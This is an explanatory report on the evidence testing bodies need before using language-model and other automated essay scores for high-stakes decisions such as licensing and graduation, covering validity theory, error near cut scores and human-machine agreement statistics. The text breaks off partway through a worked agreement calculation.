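# Generative AI in High-Stakes Testing: What Evidence Is Enough Before Scores Are Used

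## What is a high-stakes test, and how does a language model score it?

Automated scoring is the use of a computer program to score answers that test takers write or speak. Testing specialists call such an answer a constructed response, as opposed to one picked from a list. Such programs date from the 1960s, and several large tests already rely on them. A newer kind is the large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on very large quantities of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A testing body can give a general-purpose LLM an exam question, the scoring criteria and a candidate's answer, and ask for a score. Whether that score should decide who graduates or gets a licence depends on the evidence behind it, and what counts as evidence depends on what the test is for and how the program produces the score.

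### Stakes for test takers and stakes for schools

A test is high-stakes when its score has important consequences. For the test taker, the score may determine whether they get a diploma, a university place, a licence to practise a profession or a visa. The stakes depend on how the score is used, so an essay task that a teacher sets for practice becomes high-stakes when a licensing board sets the same task.

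New Jersey's graduation test is a clear example of a high-stakes test. Students take it in grade 11, and the result is either "Graduation Ready" or "Not Yet Graduation Ready". The cut score, the lowest score that counts as "Graduation Ready", is 450, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A student who scores 449 falls short but can retake the test, submit a score from an approved substitute test, or appeal with a portfolio of work. These options lower the stakes but do not remove them.

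Other tests matter to the school as well as to the pupil, and sometimes more to the school. New Jersey also tests younger pupils, and one stated purpose is to inform communities about the performance of schools and districts, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's overview for families, *New Jersey Student Learning Assessment-Adaptive (NJSLA-A)*. In England, Joanna Williamson's working paper *Principles of AI use in marking*, which the exam regulator Ofqual published in January 2026, counts as high-stakes the GCSEs and A levels that most pupils take at 16 and 18, as well as the vocational and technical qualifications that enter the public performance tables.

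The effect of a scoring error depends on how the score is used. A school rating averages the scores of many pupils, so random errors partly cancel out, but an engine that consistently scores one group of pupils too low will lower the average. An individual candidate's score has no such averaging, so a one-point error can change the result for someone at the cut score.

### What a score is supposed to mean

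A hypothetical state board licenses social workers through an exam that includes an essay. Candidates read a case file, recommend a course of action and defend it. The board scores the essay from 1 to 6 and requires a 4.

The construct is the knowledge or skill that the board means to measure, here the ability to reason soundly about a case and explain the reasoning in writing. The rubric is the written criteria for scoring a response. Under the rubric, an essay might earn a 4 if it identifies the main risk in the file and gives a reason for every recommendation, and a 3 if it identifies the risk but leaves a recommendation unsupported. Using long words is not part of this construct, so if it raises scores, they reflect something the board did not mean to measure.

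Reliability is the consistency of scores when someone repeats the scoring or the testing. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T, the average a candidate would get over endless repetitions, and an error E. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between candidates:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

If the board's essay scores have a variance of 1.0, and true differences between candidates account for 0.8 of it, reliability is 0.8. The remaining fifth is noise, perhaps from a tired rater or a case file that happened to suit some candidates. Joanna Williamson warns that engineers use "reliable" differently, to describe an AI system that keeps working as expected. Such a system can still give unreliable scores, for instance if it scores two equally good essays differently because of a trivial difference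 in wording.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of test scores. *Validity of Automated Scoring* (Michael Williamson, 2024) traces this idea to Edward Cureton, who wrote in 1951 that a test may have high validity for one purpose and low validity for another. Lee Cronbach later took the stricter position that one validates an interpretation of the data, never the test itself. The board therefore has to ask whether an essay score of 4 supports the conclusion that this person reasons about cases well enough to practise. Reliability is necessary for that but not sufficient. A program that scored essays by counting words would give the same essay the same score every time, but it would license people for writing long essays.

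### One essay under human rating

Most of the work that makes a human score trustworthy happens before scoring begins. When the New Jersey Department of Education requested bids for its new state tests, it asked contractors to describe this work step by step. Experts hold range-finding sessions, in which they read a sample of real responses and agree on the score each deserves. They then pick anchor papers from these responses to illustrate the points on the rubric. Scorers must have a four-year college degree, train on the papers, and qualify before they score. Once scoring starts, a supervisor re-reads a random selection of each scorer's work every day, and scorers regularly receive papers with an agreed score, so that the supervisor can catch anyone whose scoring has drifted.

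A rater then reads the essay. A one-word answer only has to be matched against a key, but the board's essay takes slower reading because the rater has to weigh meaning, structure, accuracy and logic against the levels in the rubric. Raters also rely on remembered examples and rules of thumb. Research on human decisions in general, which Joanna Williamson reviews, suggests that people cannot fully explain how they reach them, so human rating is not fully transparent either, though a human rater does have the capacity to understand the essay.

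Suppose one rater gives the candidate a 4 and another gives a 3. Testing bodies settle this in different ways. The American admissions test ACT has an essay scored on the same 1 to 6 scale as the board's. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes how ACT adds two scores that lie within a point of each other, which here makes 7 out of 12, and has a third reader decide when they lie further apart. LANGUAGECERT, which runs English-language tests, takes the mean of two examiners' scores (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025, *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*). In England's school exams, a single marker usually decides the score, and a second sees the script only as a quality check or after a query. The testing body then combines the essay score with any other parts of the exam, converts the total to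 its reporting scale and compares the result with the cut score.

### The same essay under machine scoring

Every machine scoring method starts by turning the essay into numbers, which requires digital text. Most candidates in England's high-stakes exams still write by hand, so software would first have to read the handwriting. Joanna Williamson points out that recognition software built on LLMs can "correct" apparent mistakes or replace the word on the page with a more common one. In a test of writing, the examiner may need to see those mistakes.

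A **feature-based engine** measures properties of the response that its designers have chosen and combines them to predict the score a human rater would give. Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, which pioneered the approach in 1966, used features such as sentence length, word count and punctuation. ACT's current engine, CRASE5, computes 39 writing features. Wood and colleagues trained it on 8,862 human-scored essays from 16 writing tasks, using a statistical procedure called gradient-boosted regression to predict the human scores from the features. For a new essay the engine returns a decimal, such as 3.589, which ACT then converts to a whole score. ACT sets the boundaries between scores so that the engine awards each score about as often as the first human rater did in the training essays. If that rater gave 4 per cent of the essays a 1, the lowest 4 per cent of predictions become 1s. On the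 licensing essay, whether 3.589 became a failing 3 or a passing 4 would therefore depend on how often the first rater had given scores of 4 or higher.

A **neural network trained on human ratings** scores essays without designers choosing which features, such as grammar or argument, it should use. The designers supply scored essays, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights, which may number in the millions, until its outputs are close to the human scores. The network ends up using whatever in the text helps predict those scores, which may be the quality of the reasoning or something that tends to accompany it, such as length.

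A **fine-tuned LLM** starts from a model that already encodes general patterns of language. Google's BERT is the usual example in this field. The designers train the model further on scored responses until it can assign a score point to a new one. For LANGUAGECERT's engine, Coniam and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on scored scripts so that it converts each script into a string of numbers representing meaning and style. They then added measures of readability, vocabulary and grammar, and used a regression model to predict scores from all of these. Many researchers count BERT as an LLM, but an engine like this outputs a number rather than text, so it is not generative AI in the ordinary sense.

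**Prompted LLM scoring** skips the training. The testing body sends a generative model such as GPT-4 a prompt with the question, the rubric, the candidate's essay and an instruction to return a score from 1 to 6. The prompt may also contain a few scored examples, typically three at most according to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a paper from ETS, the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests. The model then does what it does with any text. For every token (a word, part of a word or character) it computes

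P(next token | everything so far)

and selects one. For the licensing essay it might put 0.55 on "4" and 0.35 on "3". A setting called temperature governs the selection. Near zero the model almost always takes the likeliest token, and at higher settings it draws more freely, so that the same essay would pass on some runs and fail on others. Researchers have seen outputs vary even with the temperature at zero. Nor does the 0.55 mean that a 4 has a 55 per cent chance of being the right score. It measures how likely that token is to come next in the text, which is a different matter. The wording of the prompt makes a difference too, and so can the order of the tasks in it.

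Feature-based engines, neural networks trained on human ratings and LLMs fine-tuned on them are all trained to predict the rating a human would give. An LLM that is only prompted has no such target, and Casabianca and colleagues write that without fine-tuning on human ratings there is no explicit connection to them. The prompt gives the model the rubric but does not train the model on it, so the testing body has to check whether the scores follow the rubric.

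### What changes from one kind of engine to the next

Joanna Williamson compares the four kinds property by property. The main entries, in simplified wording, are these:

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on human ratings | Fine-tuned LLM | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can experts fully interpret how it produces a score? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the score rest on features relevant to the construct? | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
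| Does the same response always get the same score? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Can the builders fully specify the training data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Do they control the training data? | Fully | Fully | Only the fine-tuning data | No |
| Can it learn bias from human ratings? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it carry bias from other training data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

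A scoring engine stops being interpretable once it uses a neural network, even one that isn't generative. Using an LLM also means losing knowledge of the training data, because a technology company chose the text, usually without publishing a full account of it. Finally, prompting an LLM to score removes the link to human ratings. A prompted LLM does not pick up the habits of harsh or prejudiced raters by training on their scores, but it also lacks the only connection that other engines had to people trained on the rubric.

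Some of the entries simplify what happens in practice. A feature-based engine is fully interpretable only when the rule that combines its features is simple, as in an ordinary regression. Gradient-boosted regression of the kind ACT uses adds up many small decision rules and is harder to follow. The entry "not necessarily" fits a fine-tuned model that generates text better than it fits a fine-tuned BERT that sorts essays into score points, because the BERT repeats the same arithmetic each time. A prompted LLM can still pick up raters' bias if its prompt includes examples that those raters scored. Joanna Williamson lists the reliability of the scores themselves as an empirical question for all four kinds.

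### Why testing bodies want machines to score

Cost is the most obvious reason to use automated scoring. When Texas redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, it expected seven times as many constructed responses as before. State officials told the San Antonio Report that having people score all of them would cost $15 million to $20 million. The Florida Department of Education also cites lower cost to taxpayers as a reason for its automated scoring, along with faster results and more consistent application of the rubric within and across years.

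Scoring has to be fast because results have deadlines. Raters of England's exams have little time between the exam and results day. New Jersey held its spring 2026 graduation test between 16 March and 1 April, and it has scheduled the results of the spring 2027 test for 23 April. A state would struggle to meet such a timetable if people read every essay.

Both depend on the supply of raters. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports 9,690,388 reading and writing responses for that spring. At an assumed two minutes each, reading every response once would take about 323,000 hours, or about 4,000 people working full-time for two weeks. Those people would need training, and the state would need them again the following year.

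Engines that learn from human ratings need responses that people have already scored, often to the very question the engine will score. England's exam boards write new questions for each session and almost never try them out beforehand, so such responses usually don't exist when marking begins. A general-purpose LLM that could score any question when prompted with its rubric would remove this obstacle. It would also save the work of designing features, which Casabianca and colleagues name as a main part of the appeal.

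### Where machines score in 2026, and which of them are generative

New Jersey, the newest large case, began using redesigned tests in spring 2026 under a two-year, $58.7 million contract with Cambium Assessment, according to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. An engine scores most of the writing, and Cambium assumed in its proposal that 25 per cent of responses would go to human raters. A department spokesperson told reporters that an engine alone had already scored about 90 per cent of student essays in the previous year.

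The New Jersey Department of Education's *Responses to Electronic Questions* (2024), written for bidders, requires engines trained on the work of New Jersey students and on the state's own educators' reading of the rubric. It also provides for an extra human reading near the cut score, but only if the essay received the lowest possible score on both parts of the writing rubric and the student is within two points of the cut on the reporting scale. A student with 449 whose essay scored slightly above the minimum gets no extra reading under this rule.

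The spokesperson said that Cambium does not use generative AI, but this does not mean that the New Jersey engine follows a transparent set of rules, as parents may assume. Cambium Assessment stated in 2022 that its production scoring used neural networks, more recently including transformers, the type of network on which today's LLMs are built. If the New Jersey engine works the same way, it belongs in one of the two middle columns of the table.

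Texas has used an engine from the same company since December 2023. In spring 2024 the engine alone set the score for about 72 per cent of responses and human raters set the rest, which is called hybrid scoring. The Texas Education Agency promises that people will score at least a quarter of responses. The agency distinguishes the engine from generative AI, and in the Gatesville Messenger's *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on STAAR exams* a spokesperson said it uses features of writing quality, such as syntax, spelling and paragraphing, and features of meaning. Some school districts have disputed its scores. Florida also uses Cambium's engine, with additional human scoring for certain types of response.

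ACT, whose test is used in university admissions, introduced its essay-scoring engine for international candidates in October 2022 and extended it to three more programmes by December 2023. The engine gives one of the two ratings and a person gives the other. It uses 39 features and is a later version of the approach in Page's program, not a generative model. Automated essay scoring is also well established in the GRE, which many graduate schools ask for, and in TOEFL, an English test taken mostly by people who hope to study abroad.

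English-language tests differ in how far they automate the scoring of writing. Coniam and colleagues report that a number of high-stakes tests still use only human examiners for writing, and that fully automated scoring without supervision remains comparatively rare. In 2025, when they compared the scoring engine for their employer's academic test with human scores, the test reported the mean of two human ratings. They decided against a generative model for the engine because they associate generative scoring with drift and unexplainable variation. They also wanted features they could relate to the rating scale and a model that was stable without enormous amounts of data. England's regulated exams are even further from automated scoring, since Ofqual's rules exclude AI as the sole marker.

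None of the programmes here whose scoring engines are documented lets a prompted LLM set the score. Their operational record covers several years and many millions of responses, but those engines were trained on human ratings, so a testing body cannot use that record as evidence for a prompted LLM. The evidence on generative scoring so far comes from research. For example, Casabianca and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a scorer on data from standardised tests that people and older engines had already scored.

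## Why do higher stakes call for stronger evidence?

Evidence that supports using a program's essay scores for one purpose may not support using them for another. If the program misjudges a practice essay, the teacher can overrule it the next morning, but after the same error on a licensing essay, the candidate may lose a job offer and wait months for another attempt.

Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025), in *Technology-Based Assessment*, point out that high-stakes decisions such as admission or licensing are often hard to reverse, whereas a teacher can more easily undo a decision about what a pupil should practise next. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint code of three American professional associations, has no separate section for technology-based tests. Under the code, these tests must meet the same requirements as any others, so how good a test must be still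 depends mainly on its purpose.

### From an essay to a licence in four inferences

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treats validation as evaluating an argument. The testing body first writes down every claim that leads from a response to a decision, then examines how well the evidence supports each one. The usual version of this argument has four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

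The hypothetical board that licenses social workers and requires a 4 on its essay relies on four inferences. The scoring inference goes from the essay to the score. The board claims that a 4 reflects what the rubric describes, and can support this with the quality of the rubric, the training of the raters and its tests of the engine. The generalisation inference goes from this score to the one the candidate would get on other case files, on other days and from other scorers, and consistency across tasks supports it. The extrapolation inference goes from exam essays to work with real clients. To support it, the board might compare exam scores with supervisors' ratings of the same people in training. The decision inference goes from that estimate of ability to granting or refusing a licence. Its support includes the reasons for setting the cut score at 4 and the results of licensing people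 on that basis.

Each inference depends on the ones before it. Burstein and LaFlair (2024), who work for the language-test company Duolingo, point out in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* that a scoring system biased against some group undermines the whole argument, however strong the evidence for the other inferences. A rough calculation shows how doubt accumulates. If a board is 95 per cent sure of each of the four inferences, and they could fail independently, it can be only about 81 per cent sure of all four. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole argument, it would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of each inference.

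Replacing raters with an engine can affect more than the scoring inference. Suppose the engine gives extra credit for length. People who write long essays tend to do so on every task, so the scores would be consistent and the evidence for generalisation would look excellent. The extrapolation would still fail, because writing long essays does not show that someone is good at casework. A board whose evidence for extrapolation came from human scores therefore has to check it again with the engine's scores.

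Even careful studies can leave an inference without support. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, compared eight scoring models for a French certification test, using 27,000 exam essays with two raters each and another 961 with at least nine each. They checked how the models performed on unfamiliar essays, whether the models were biased by factors such as gender or native language, and whether wrong predictions could be identified. This goes well beyond common practice in computing research, where, they report, most studies use the same English dataset and a single measure of agreement. But they had no independent measures of the candidates' French for comparison. Their study therefore supports claims about scoring and generalisation, but a body that awards certificates would need other evidence for extrapolation.

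### Why evidence for feedback does not transfer to licensing

Kane agrees with Cronbach that one never validates the test itself, and asks for evidence about each proposed use of the scores. More ambitious claims need more support. Evidence for an interpretation does not by itself validate a use that builds on it, and a board can reject the use without rejecting the interpretation.

Suppose a university tries a scoring engine on 500 practice essays. The students find the scores helpful, and their second drafts are better than their first. This is good evidence for using the engine for feedback, which only requires it to show writers roughly how good their essays are. The engine could score every essay a point too low and still give useful feedback, as long as better drafts got higher scores.

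The licensing board would learn little from that trial about the difference between a 3 and a 4 or about how candidates write when a licence depends on the result, and nothing about who practises safely. Licensing candidates, unlike the practising students, have a reason to fool the engine. Joanna Williamson quotes a 2012 framework for evaluating automated scoring, according to which test takers are "very likely" to adapt if they know that a machine will score them, for instance by concentrating on what the machine can analyse. An accuracy figure from essays written under other conditions may then be misleading. In Williamson's reading, the research supports no general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and each qualification needs evidence from its own candidates, constructs and types of question.

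How a board should divide its effort also depends on how the scores will be used. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework for medical educators, recommends collecting evidence for every inference but concentrating on the most questionable assumptions, which differ from one decision to another. The doubtful assumption may be that students understand the score, if it is used for feedback, or that an essay about a case file predicts anything about practice, if it is used to grant a licence.

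### Why the consequences count

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that a validity judgement must cover both the evidence for interpreting and using scores in a particular way and the actual and potential consequences of doing so.

A bad outcome does not always make a test invalid. Messick names two main ways scores go wrong. In construct under-representation, the test misses part of what it should measure, as when a scoring engine cannot follow an argument from one paragraph to the next. In construct-irrelevant variance, something else affects the score, as when poor spelling lowers the score on a test of reasoning about cases. If a group of candidates fails more often for one of these reasons, the test has a measurement problem, which weakens the case for using its scores. If the group fails more often because its members had worse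 training, and the scores reflect this accurately, Messick regards the result as a problem of social policy. The board therefore has to find out whether a bad consequence occurred and what caused it.

Messick also noted that the argument in an argument-based approach may be incomplete. In an early example, Kane listed seven assumptions behind a test that placed students in remedial algebra or calculus. None covered the use of a total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. A board that accepts a single score from an essay engine makes a similar assumption, perhaps without noticing that fluent prose can make up for missing the main risk in the file.

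Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that consequences should not be part of validity. In Cizek's view, the term has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it, and this has harmed both theory and practice. Separating them would make clear that different methods suit each, but it would not reduce what the licensing board has to show. The board would still have to defend its use of the scores, although Cizek would not call that defense validation.

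### How the cost of error sets the burden of proof

Kane and Messick explain which claims need evidence. How much evidence is enough is an older question in the philosophy of science. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argues that because no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, we need to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence.

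In testing, somebody has to decide whether the scores count. That makes it less important to settle the objection that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. Rudner replied to this objection that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His reply is not decisive, because the scientist could report the probability tentatively too.

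Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas takes the term from Carl Hempel in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Hempel distinguished four outcomes: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. A rule for accepting hypotheses makes sense only once we have decided how good or bad each outcome is. Hempel was also clear that values are not evidence. The harm of wrongly failing a candidate makes it more important for the board to be sure an engine is accurate before relying on it, but it does not make the engine any less accurate.

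Some philosophers accepted this but wanted to leave the weighing of consequences to the people who apply the science. Douglas answers that scientists make risky choices long before they report a conclusion, and that decision-makers never see many of those choices. Her main example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error.

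Engine testing involves a similar choice. If a vendor's analysts leave out the essays on which human raters disagreed, the engine will probably look more accurate, because those essays are harder to score. A board that receives only the final figure cannot weigh that risk. Changing the pass mark for engines will not help much either, because it only trades wrong approvals against wrong refusals. To reduce both, the board needs a larger or better study.

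### A threshold for using the scores

Hempel's four outcomes lead to a rule. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the scores are fit for the proposed use. Let L be the loss from using unfit scores and G the loss from refusing fit ones, each compared with the right decision in that situation.

| | The scores are fit | The scores are unfit |
|---|---|---|
| The board uses them | 0 | L |
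| The board refuses them | G | 0 |

If the board uses the scores, it expects to lose (1 − p) × L. If it refuses them, it expects to lose p × G. Using them is better when

(1 − p) × L < p × G

Adding p × L to both sides gives L < p × (L + G), so the board should use the scores if

p > L / (L + G)

When using unfit scores is as bad as refusing fit ones, the threshold is 0.5, and the board can go with whichever is more likely. When it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. For a feedback tool, rejecting a good one may be the worse mistake. If a bad tool would harm a teacher a quarter as much as a good one would help, the threshold is 0.2, and it is reasonable to try a tool that will probably disappoint.

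The same rule in terms of odds shows what this means for the evidence:

p / (1 − p) > L / G

Suppose the board starts at even odds that the scores are fit. If L = 19G, its evidence must be more than 19 times as likely when the scores are fit as when they are unfit. Suppose also that a fit engine is three times as likely as an unfit one to get a good result in a validation study. If L = G, one good result is enough. If L = 19G, the board needs three independent good results, because two give a factor of only 9 and three give 27. Higher stakes therefore call for more studies, or for studies that an unfit engine would be less likely to pass.

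A threshold of 0.95 for the probability that scores are fit for use is different from the 5 per cent significance level in statistics. The significance level limits how often a statistical test would reject a true hypothesis. It does not give the probability that the scores are fit for use, which also depends on how plausible their fitness was before the evidence was considered.

No board can measure p, L and G exactly, and fitness is a matter of degree. The rule also adds up losses that fall on different people. Most of L falls on candidates and on the clients of people who should not have passed, whereas much of G is money and time that the board would have saved. A board that looks only at its own budget will set L too low. Some people would also say that no savings can compensate for failing someone who deserved to pass, and would want a higher threshold than the rule gives. Still, a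 board that uses the rule has to say which losses it is counting, and this is close to what Rudner thought objectivity required.

### What a scoring error does near the cut score

To see what L contains, suppose the board reports results on a longer scale and the scoring error is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. A candidate who deserves a score 2 points above the cut fails if the error is more than one standard deviation below the mean, which happens 16 per cent of the time. A candidate who deserves a score 6 points above the cut fails only if the error is more than three standard deviations below the mean, which happens 0.13 per cent of the time.

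Now suppose a machine has the same random error but also scores everyone 1 point too low. In general, for a candidate who deserves m points above the cut,

P(fail) = Φ(−(m + b) / σ)

where b is the bias (here −1), σ is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For the candidate with a margin of 2 points this is Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent.

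| Score the candidate deserves | Wrong result | Without bias | With a bias of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 above the cut | Fails | 0.13% | 0.62% |
| 4 above the cut | Fails | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 above the cut | Fails | 16% | 31% |
| 2 below the cut | Passes | 16% | 6.7% |

An engine that scores one point too harshly nearly doubles the failures among deserving candidates close to the cut, even though one point is only half the standard deviation of the error and might look harmless in a report on average accuracy. The harshness also makes wrong passes less common, which protects clients but hurts candidates. Which error matters more depends on how the scores are used. A board that licenses surgeons has reason to fear wrong passes most, whereas a state that awards school diplomas may worry more about wrong failures.

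For feedback there is no cut score, and a student whose practice essay gets one point too few has lost very little.

### Errors that average out and errors that everyone shares

The usual remedy for random error is to set more tasks. If the errors on n tasks are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error of the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With four tasks, the board's standard deviation falls from 2 points to 1, and a candidate whose deserved score is 2 points above the cut fails 2.3 per cent of the time instead of 16. Averaging does not reduce a bias that is the same on every task. With the machine's bias of −1, the same candidate still fails 16 per cent of the time after four tasks.

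For a candidate with a smaller margin, adding tasks makes a wrong result more likely. Someone who deserves a score half a point above the cut fails 60 per cent of the time when the biased machine scores one task, 69 per cent with four and 84 per cent with sixteen. Adding tasks makes the test more reliable, but it also brings this candidate's average closer to a score half a point below the cut.

A machine's errors can do more damage than human errors of the same size because they may be less likely to cancel out. If different raters score a candidate's four essays, one rater's harshness may be partly offset by another's leniency. If one engine scores all four, any general harshness affects every score. According to ETS guidance cited by Joanna Williamson, disagreements between two people reflect their individual judgements, but disagreements between a machine and a person can also contain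 systematic differences. Raters who trained together may share habits too, so the difference is one of degree.

Running a prompted LLM five times on each essay and averaging the scores reduces the effect of variation between runs. But if the model favours long answers, it will probably do so in all five runs.

A board can correct a uniform bias by adding a point to every score, but it has to find the bias first, which requires a trustworthy standard of comparison. A bias that affects only some candidates is harder to correct because no single adjustment is right for everyone.

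### What else raises or lowers the demand

Reversibility lowers L, because a mistake does less harm if it is corrected quickly. The most common correction is a retake. If the attempts are independent, the candidate with a margin of 2 points fails twice in a row only 2.5 per cent of the time without bias, but 9.5 per cent of the time with the biased machine. The 9.5 per cent figure is too low if the engine scores something in the candidate's way of writing too low, because the error will then recur at the next attempt. Retakes also let more people pass who should fail. Without bias, a candidate who deserves a score 2 points below the cut has a 29 per cent chance of passing at least once in two attempts. A retake also cannot give back a job or a university place that went to someone else in the meantime.

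The weight of the machine score also matters. If the essay counts for a quarter of the total, a bias of −1 on the essay lowers the total by a quarter of a point. With the same overall random error as before, the candidate with a margin of 2 points fails 19 per cent of the time instead of 31. Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang, quoted by Joanna Williamson, consider it obvious that a machine score needs broader and deeper support when it largely determines the result than when an objectively scored section outweighs it. They also ask for more support when the machine score is the only score than when it is used only to check a human score.

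Licensing bodies have long limited how much depends on complex tasks. When the American exams for architects, doctors and accountants introduced computer-based performance tasks, they all kept large multiple-choice sections. Bennett and colleagues explain that the exams needed these sections to be reliable enough for licensing decisions.

Both the harm from a defective engine and the savings from a sound one grow with the number of test takers. California's state tests had more than 3 million test takers in spring 2019, and a defective engine could misjudge a great many of them in the same way. But if L and G both double, their ratio stays the same, and so does the threshold. A large programme still has good reason to collect more evidence, because a validation study costs about the same whether 3,000 or 3 million people take the test, while the harm it can prevent is a thousand times greater.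 The threshold rises only if harm grows faster than savings, for example because the programme could not rescore so many responses in time.

### Human rating is flawed too

Supporters of automated scoring object that human raters do not meet this standard either. Raters tire, disagree and have prejudices, and rejecting a good engine gives up its savings in time and money. Some tests may then drop written answers altogether. Bennett and colleagues name cost as one reason early computer-based tests were largely multiple-choice.

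Much of this is right. Messick recommended weighing a proposed use of a test against the alternatives, and the alternative here is human rating with its actual errors. Suppose human scores have a random error of 2 points, as in the example, and an unbiased engine's scores have a random error of 1.5. The candidate whose true score is 2 points above the pass mark would then fail 9 per cent of the time under the engine and 16 per cent under human raters. Refusing the engine would harm deserving candidates, and this harm should be counted in G. If counting it raised G from a nineteenth of L to a quarter of L, the threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.8.

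But the board has to know that the engine is unbiased. If the engine with the smaller random error is also 1 point too harsh, the candidate fails 25 per cent of the time, more often than under the human raters. The engine is better for this candidate only if it is less than half a point too harsh. Claiming that a machine scores better than people is also more ambitious than claiming that it predicts their scores, so on Kane's principle it needs more support.

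Flaws in human rating also weaken the case for scoring engines, because most engines learn from human scores and testing bodies judge nearly all engines by comparison with them. As Joanna Williamson explains, the case for the machine can often be no stronger than the evidence for human marking. A board that has little faith in its raters can't use agreement with them to show that the engine is sound. It needs another standard, such as essays that several experts have scored with particular care, or later measures of how well candidates do the job.

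In 2015, Bennett and Zhang advised testing bodies to keep using well-trained human raters unless a broad base of evidence justified doing without them, mainly because people understand what they read and computers did not yet. That argument is weaker against an LLM that can summarise an essay and criticise its reasoning than it was against engines that counted features. But a good summary is not evidence that the score is right, so the board would still have to test the scores directly.

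## What does agreement with human raters prove?

The usual direct test of a scoring engine is to have it and trained raters score the same responses, then compare the scores. Studies often report the result as a single number. That number depends partly on how much the candidates differ and how consistent the raters are, and it cannot show whether the raters were right, so a high one does not prove that the engine works.

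### Five statistics

Let M be the machine's score for a response and H a human rater's score for the same response. The two simplest statistics count matches:

exact agreement = share of responses with M = H

adjacent agreement = share of responses with |M − H| ≤ 1

Some researchers reserve "adjacent" for scores exactly one point apart. Exact and adjacent agreement both make a scoring engine look more accurate than it is when most candidates get one of two or three scores. If human raters give 60 per cent of responses a 4, a program that gives every response a 4 regardless of its content reaches 60 per cent exact agreement.

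Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for this:

QWK = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

D(observed) is the average of (M − H)² over all responses. D(chance) is the average that would result from pairing the machine's scores with the human scores at random. Squaring makes a two-point gap count four times as much as a one-point gap. QWK is 1 when all scores match and 0 when the machine does no better than random pairing, which is what the program that always gives a 4 would get. An equivalent formula is

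QWK = 2 Cov(M, H) / (Var(M) + Var(H) + (mean M − mean H)²)

Many studies report the ordinary correlation between engine and human scores instead of quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). If an engine scores everyone a point too low, or squeezes all scores towards the middle, the correlation can still be perfect, but QWK falls.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) picks out general harshness or leniency:

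SMD = (mean M − mean H) / SD(H)

Here SD(H) is the standard deviation of the human scores. An SMD near zero is reassuring only alongside other figures, because a program that gave everyone the average human score would also have an SMD of zero.

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) measures how well the machine predicts a human score free of rater error. A human rating H consists of a true score T, here the average over endless raters, and an error E. If the error has nothing to do with the machine's score, then

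mean of (M − H)² = mean of (M − T)² + Var(E)

So the machine is closer to the true score than to a single rating. Where two people have scored the same responses, half the average squared difference between their ratings is an estimate of Var(E). Subtracting it gives

PRMSE = 1 − (mean of (M − H)² − Var(E)) / (Var(H) − Var(E))

Suppose ratings of the board's licensing essay have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.2 is rater error, and the average squared difference between the engine's scores and those ratings is 0.5. PRMSE subtracts the rater error from both figures, giving 1 − (0.5 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2), or about 0.63. Without that correction the result would be 0.5, because rater error that nobody could predict would count against the engine.

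### How 97 per cent agreement becomes 0.54

Casabianca and colleagues had GPT-4 score 246 TOEFL essays on a scale from 1 to 5. ETS's feature-based engine, e-rater, had also scored these essays. This compares two machines, but agreement between a machine and a person is calculated the same way. The table shows the percentage of essays with each pair of scores. E-rater gave no essay a 1.

| | e-rater: 2 | e-rater: 3 | e-rater: 4 | e-rater: 5 |
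|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4: 2 | 4.1 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4: 3 | 1.2 | 19.9 | 22.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4: 4 | 0 | 6.1 | 25.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4: 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The scores match for 50 per cent of the essays, differ by one point for 46.8 per cent and differ by two points for 3.2 per cent. The two engines are therefore within a point of each other on 97 per cent of essays. The observed squared disagreement is

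D(observed) = 0.468 × 1 + 0.032 × 4 = 0.596

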